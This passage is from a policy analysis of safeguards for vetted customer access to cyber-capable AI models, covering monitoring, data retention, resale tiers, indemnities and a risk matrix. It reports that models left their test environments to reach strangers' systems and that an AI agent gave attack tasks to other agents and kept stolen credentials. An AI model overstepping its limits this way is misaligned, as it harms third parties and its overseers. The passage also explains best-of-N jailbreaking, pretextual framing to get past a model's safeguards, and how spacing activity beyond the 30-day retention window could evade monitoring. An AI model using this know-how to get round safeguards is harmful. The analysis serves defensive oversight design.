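| Background checks | Deployer's word | Misuse | Anyone without a record |
| Limits on outgoing connections | Deployer's word | Unsafe operation | A mistake in the settings |

The AI company's platform mostly enforces requirements that prevent diversion. The company can observe logins and user numbers because they pass through its own systems, but it can't observe an employee's past or the deployer's firewall this way. This gap matters because a wrong network setting contributed to the incident at Irregular, a testing company whose exercises reached real systems.

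An AI company could turn some of a deployer's promises into conditions of access. For example, it could keep a workspace inactive until a small test program, run on the machines where the model will work, has tried and failed to reach an outside website. A dishonest deployer could run the program elsewhere, but an honest one would discover a faulty setup before the model did any damage.

### Watching how customers use the model

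Since 9 June 2026 Anthropic has kept prompts and answers from its Mythos-class models for 30 days, including those of business customers who had previously arranged for it to keep nothing. According to Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, automated systems check this data for signs of harm. By default no employee can read the conversations, but a small set of approved reviewers may open one through a controlled route, for example after a flag. A log that the reviewers can't alter records each access. Anthropic deletes the data after 30 days unless its systems have flagged it or the law requires it to be kept.

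The company keeps the data because some attacks can't be detected from a single request. In "best-of-N" jailbreaking, for example, an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden request, hoping the model will answer one. Suppose each variation has a 1 in 1,000 chance of success. A single failed attempt looks harmless, but 500 attempts have about a 39% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰). Anyone who can see all 500 together will recognise the attack.

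Other patterns are subtler. Channel Insider's *OpenAI Challenges Anthropic’s Data Retention Approach With a Privacy-Focused Alternative* relays an example of someone who asks about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation and, in a later one, about remote access or what security tools can detect.

Monitoring can reveal what Larkfield's SOC 2 report missed. If one of the twelve engineers points the model at a competitor's website, the site's address appears in the conversation. If a contractor gives a login to a friend, the account may show activity at unusual hours on unfamiliar code. If the model mistakenly accesses the live payroll system overnight, the access is visible in its commands.

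After granting access, the AI company still sees only the conversation. An approved test on a bank may use the same commands as an attack on it, and the Chinese-backed hackers of 2025 told Claude they were doing defensive work. A reviewer who is unsure could ask an in-house red team for the advance approval that Anthropic requires for each test. If testers supplied a list of permitted targets before each test, software could check the targets in the conversation against it, but Anthropic's published requirements don't include such a list.

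False alarms are the other difficulty. If 10 of 100,000 sessions are misuse, a detector that catches 9 of them and wrongly flags 1% of the honest sessions would produce about 1,009 flags. Somebody would have to read them all, and fewer than 1 in 100 would be real. In a programme with many users whose job is to attack computers, the share of honest sessions that look suspicious would probably be much higher than 1%.

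Coupang's attacker waited about three months between testing forged login passes and copying data on a large scale. If someone spread their work with a model over as long a period, routine deletion after 30 days could remove the early records before the later work began, unless something in them had already been flagged.

### What has monitoring found so far?

Much of what Anthropic has published about detected misuse describes particular operations. In August 2025 it reported that a criminal had used Claude Code, its programming tool, to automate reconnaissance, credential theft and break-ins, potentially affecting at least 17 organisations. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) cites the case as an example of a model turned into a weapon and adds that the targets included healthcare, emergency services and religious institutions.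 Anthropic's September 2026 report covers an operation against roughly 50 organisations, in which one AI agent gave attack tasks to others and kept stolen credentials between sessions, according to *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026).

These reports show that monitoring finds serious attackers. The figures of 17 and 50 count targets, not accounts, and they don't establish a trend because they describe two separate operations that happened to come to light. They don't show how many similar operations went unnoticed or how many accounts the company examined to find these two. They also don't show whether the account holders were vetted members or had any certificate, which we would need to know to test whether certificates predict misuse.

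Counting banned accounts would leave most of the same questions open. One person can open twenty accounts and lose all of them. If the total doubles, misuse may have doubled or the detector may have improved. A low total among vetted customers could mean that vetting works or that skilled customers hide their misuse well.

An AI company could make its counts of detected misuse more informative by testing its own monitoring, as GAO tested the regulators of radioactive material. For example, trusted testers at approved customers could stage 30 cases of misuse without warning the reviewers. If monitoring caught 24 of them, its detection rate would be about 80%. If it also detected 20 real cases in a year, the estimated true total would be about 25. With only 30 tests, the plausible range for that total would be roughly 22 to 33. Real attackers are probably harder to catch than staged ones, so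 even 33 could be too low.

### Passing access on to customers

A vetted organisation may want to sell what it does with the model. Anthropic's approval covers internal use, meaning work on the organisation's own code and systems, and each service or product for outsiders needs separate approval. Anthropic distinguishes three kinds:

| Kind of offering | What the outside customer can do | Status, early December 2026 |
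|---|---|---|
| Managed service | Receives finished work, such as a report, that the provider's staff have reviewed | Open to applications |
| Constrained product | Uses a tool built on the model, but can't direct the model or see its raw output | Open for Defense Access only, and Anthropic must be able to retain data |
| Unconstrained product | May be able to prompt the model | Not available |

As with the Mythos scans, the test is whether strangers can direct the model. If a penetration-testing firm runs the model for a hospital, Anthropic has had a chance to vet the people typing the instructions. If the firm instead sold access through a chat window, every buyer would have a hacking model and Anthropic would know nothing about any of them. That would effectively be diversion, because thousands of strangers would get access on the basis of the firm's certificate and professional record.

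The rules for managed services depend largely on providers' promises. In the October version of its guide, Anthropic asks the provider to confirm six security commitments and name a company officer who signs off. Anthropic can check that the provider keeps this work in its own workspace, but cannot directly see what the provider sends to its clients. Anthropic can remove a provider for serving outsiders without approval, which matters more to a firm whose business depends on the model than to one that uses it only occasionally.

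In early October, Anthropic was not yet reviewing applications for any products. By December, it was accepting applications for constrained products. It is opening its products in order, starting with those that give strangers the least control, which seems right.

### Notices, overseers and indemnities

Contracts can make a customer responsible for what the AI company can't see. OpenAI's biology terms, for example, require customers to have a named overseer and report suspected problems within 24 hours.

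The 24-hour reporting deadline helps only if somebody notices the problem. Coupang took months to notice a theft, and two of the three organisations that Claude broke into during Irregular's exercises didn't know until Anthropic told them. Customers can also lose access by reporting, so they may be tempted to decide that a minor incident doesn't count. The named overseer probably helps more, because someone who must review the programme's accounts every week is more likely to find an unauthorised user.

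As in the cyber programme, the customer must also indemnify OpenAI against third parties' claims over use that breaks the terms, unless it is a government body that cannot legally accept such a clause. If Larkfield had joined the programme, it would have a strong financial reason to supervise its staff. The indemnity would not deter a shell company with no assets, which is more likely to have bad intentions. It also doesn't help victims who never find out who attacked them.

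### Matching the access to the risk

Customers who can only type questions don't need the same safeguards as outsiders who can copy the model. The paper by Hurel and colleagues for the British think tank RUSI has a matrix that pairs kinds of access with kinds of risk. It rates a pair high if the access is a main route to the harm and the harm would be significantly harder to cause without it. It rates a pair medium if the access helps meaningfully but isn't the main route, and low if the access contributes little.

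The table shows five of the matrix's eight rows and five of its eight columns, in simpler words.

| Access to | Theft of the model | Getting round its safeguards | Turning it into a weapon | Stolen credentials | Access that outlasts permission |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts and answers | Medium | High | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| The model's internals, to read | High | Medium | Medium | Medium | Not rated |
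| The model's internals, to change | Medium | High | High | Medium | High |
| Tools and network connections | Not rated | Medium | Not rated | Not rated | High |
| The computers that run it | Medium | Low | Medium | High | High |

Nearly all vetted customers are in the top row. Their most serious rating is for getting round safeguards, which customers do through their prompts, so auditing their password security wouldn't reduce that risk. Stolen credentials and leftover access are risks for most kinds of access, so Hurel and colleagues recommend managing both in every case. They suggest hardware keys, monitoring for unusual behaviour, credentials that expire automatically, and assessing the outsider's security before access begins. A certificate could form part of that assessment. They make developers responsible for all the technical controls and treat nearly all the others as a shared responsibility,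 which roughly matches the split between what a platform can enforce and what a customer has to promise.

The ratings are expert judgements that Hurel and colleagues call indicative. They draw on three workshops in late 2025 and input from 39 experts in all, and Google supported the project. The matrix covers outside evaluators who test models, and several rows don't apply to ordinary customers because few of them will ever see a model's internals.

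The matrix has a more serious gap in its row for tools and network connections. The row covers attackers using these to get in, for example by hiding instructions in a document that the model reads, but omits the risk of a model using them to reach strangers' systems. Hurel and colleagues recognise misbehaviour by the model itself as a category of risk but concentrate on risks that people cause. In July 2026, two months after they published, Anthropic revealed that its models had reached strangers' systems from test environments run by Irregular, which the paper lists as an example of an evaluator. A version for deployers would need a column for unsafe operation, where tools and network connections would probably be rated high.

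### Customers whose data nobody may keep

Many organisations can't let a supplier store their conversations. A law firm holds privileged documents, for example, and a bank holds information that could move share prices. Red teams also object because their transcripts may describe unfixed flaws in detail. Someone who stole 30 days of these transcripts from an AI company could use them to break into hundreds of organisations. Channel Insider reports that Anthropic expected its retention rule to be "unpopular with customers who have come to expect zero retention".

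Anthropic already exempts some organisations from data retention for its Fable or Mythos models, and they can use the whole cyber programme internally without it. Automatic screening still checks their individual requests, but Anthropic cannot detect patterns that appear only across requests. If exemptions go to the banks and hospitals with the most sensitive data, some of the most attractive targets for credential thieves will also be among the least closely monitored.

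Both companies have proposed solutions. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes a system, designed with more than 100 customers, that keeps conversations in cloud storage the customer controls and encrypts with its own keys. Anthropic's automated systems analyse a rolling window of traffic there for signs of serious misuse or stolen credentials, and send any flags to the customer. A public beta opened on 23 November. According to Abdullahi (2026), in *Anthropic's Claude Misuse Beta*, the customer's security team reviews the flagged transcripts and reports back to Anthropic.

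OpenAI announced its version in August, and Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) presented it as a challenge to Anthropic's policy. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes automated systems that also look for patterns without any employee reading the content. But OpenAI receives a limited signal showing the category and severity of the problem, and can act on it. The customer can appeal by choosing to share the conversation. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* pointed out that nobody outside OpenAI could yet check that the system worked as described. OpenAI planned to publish the technical details in September.

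Who receives the flag matters most when the customer itself is misusing its access. If a thief has stolen a Larkfield engineer's login, Larkfield's security team wants to know and is best placed to investigate. But if Larkfield is secretly reselling its access, a flag sent to Larkfield warns the culprit. Anthropic's announcement doesn't make clear whether Anthropic also learns of the flag. OpenAI's signal would at least reach someone outside the customer.

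Customer-held storage also shifts work to the customer, who now has to staff the queue of alerts, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud*. A large bank already has people who do this at night, but a firm with 30 employees may leave weekend alerts until Monday, so an AI company should ask applicants who reads them. A SOC 2 report could help here, because an accountant can check how quickly a company responds to alerts.

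### Who judges the customers?

Anthropic may narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that violates its policies. OpenAI's biology terms also let it suspend or end access at its sole discretion, without a refund. A customer that built its security work around a model could lose access because of a false alarm.

The AI company also has a conflict of interest, because it earns money from the customers it watches. It may be slower to cut off a large bank than a freelance researcher. FedRAMP's approval of Microsoft's GCC High showed how hard it is to refuse a service that important organisations already depend on, and it may be similarly hard to refuse an important customer. The company could also be too harsh on a critic or a competitor, and outsiders would have trouble telling.

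It would help if AI companies published their thresholds for reporting users to the police. Brinsa (2026), in *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can*, describes two cases in which Anthropic reported users over threats, and objects that the company has published no threshold for doing so. In one, Anthropic banned a man who had allegedly threatened to kill its chief executive. The man said he was joking, and as of early September the police had not charged him. Reporting such a threat is easy to defend, but customers can't predict which less obvious cases a company will report.

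Monitoring can fail on the AI company's side too. According to Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic disclosed in its own risk report that its filters for biological weapons had been off for 133 million exchanges with contractors over 11 months. Customers who give up confidentiality in return for safety are entitled to some evidence that the company is monitoring.

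The best reply to these objections is to have an outside reviewer check the AI company's decisions on flags. Each quarter, the reviewer could draw a random sample of flags, including some the company dismissed, and decide each one again without knowing the customer's name or size. This would copy the feature that worked in Gujarat, where independent engineers measured the same chimneys a second time. The reviewer would need access to the conversations, so customers with strict confidentiality rules would have to opt out or nominate a reviewer they trust.

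### Harm before anyone notices

Monitoring mostly detects events after they have happened. Mythos 5's malicious Python package reached 15 real systems within about an hour, and AISI took three days to discover what its agents were doing.

How much damage an AI company can prevent by detecting misuse after granting access depends on the kind of harm. If a criminal needs 30 days to work through a list of targets and the company cuts off the account on day three, it prevents about nine tenths of the damage. If the harm comes from a single destructive command, detecting it on day three prevents none of the damage, though it may stop the next attack.

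To prevent fast harms, an AI company has to rely on controls that block the action. In every tier, Anthropic prohibits mass destruction of data, denial-of-service attacks (which overload a system until it stops working), physical damage and extortion, and its filters still stop some requests from approved members. The limit on outgoing connections matters more for a model that strays from its task, because it works even when the model has misunderstood the task and nobody is monitoring it.
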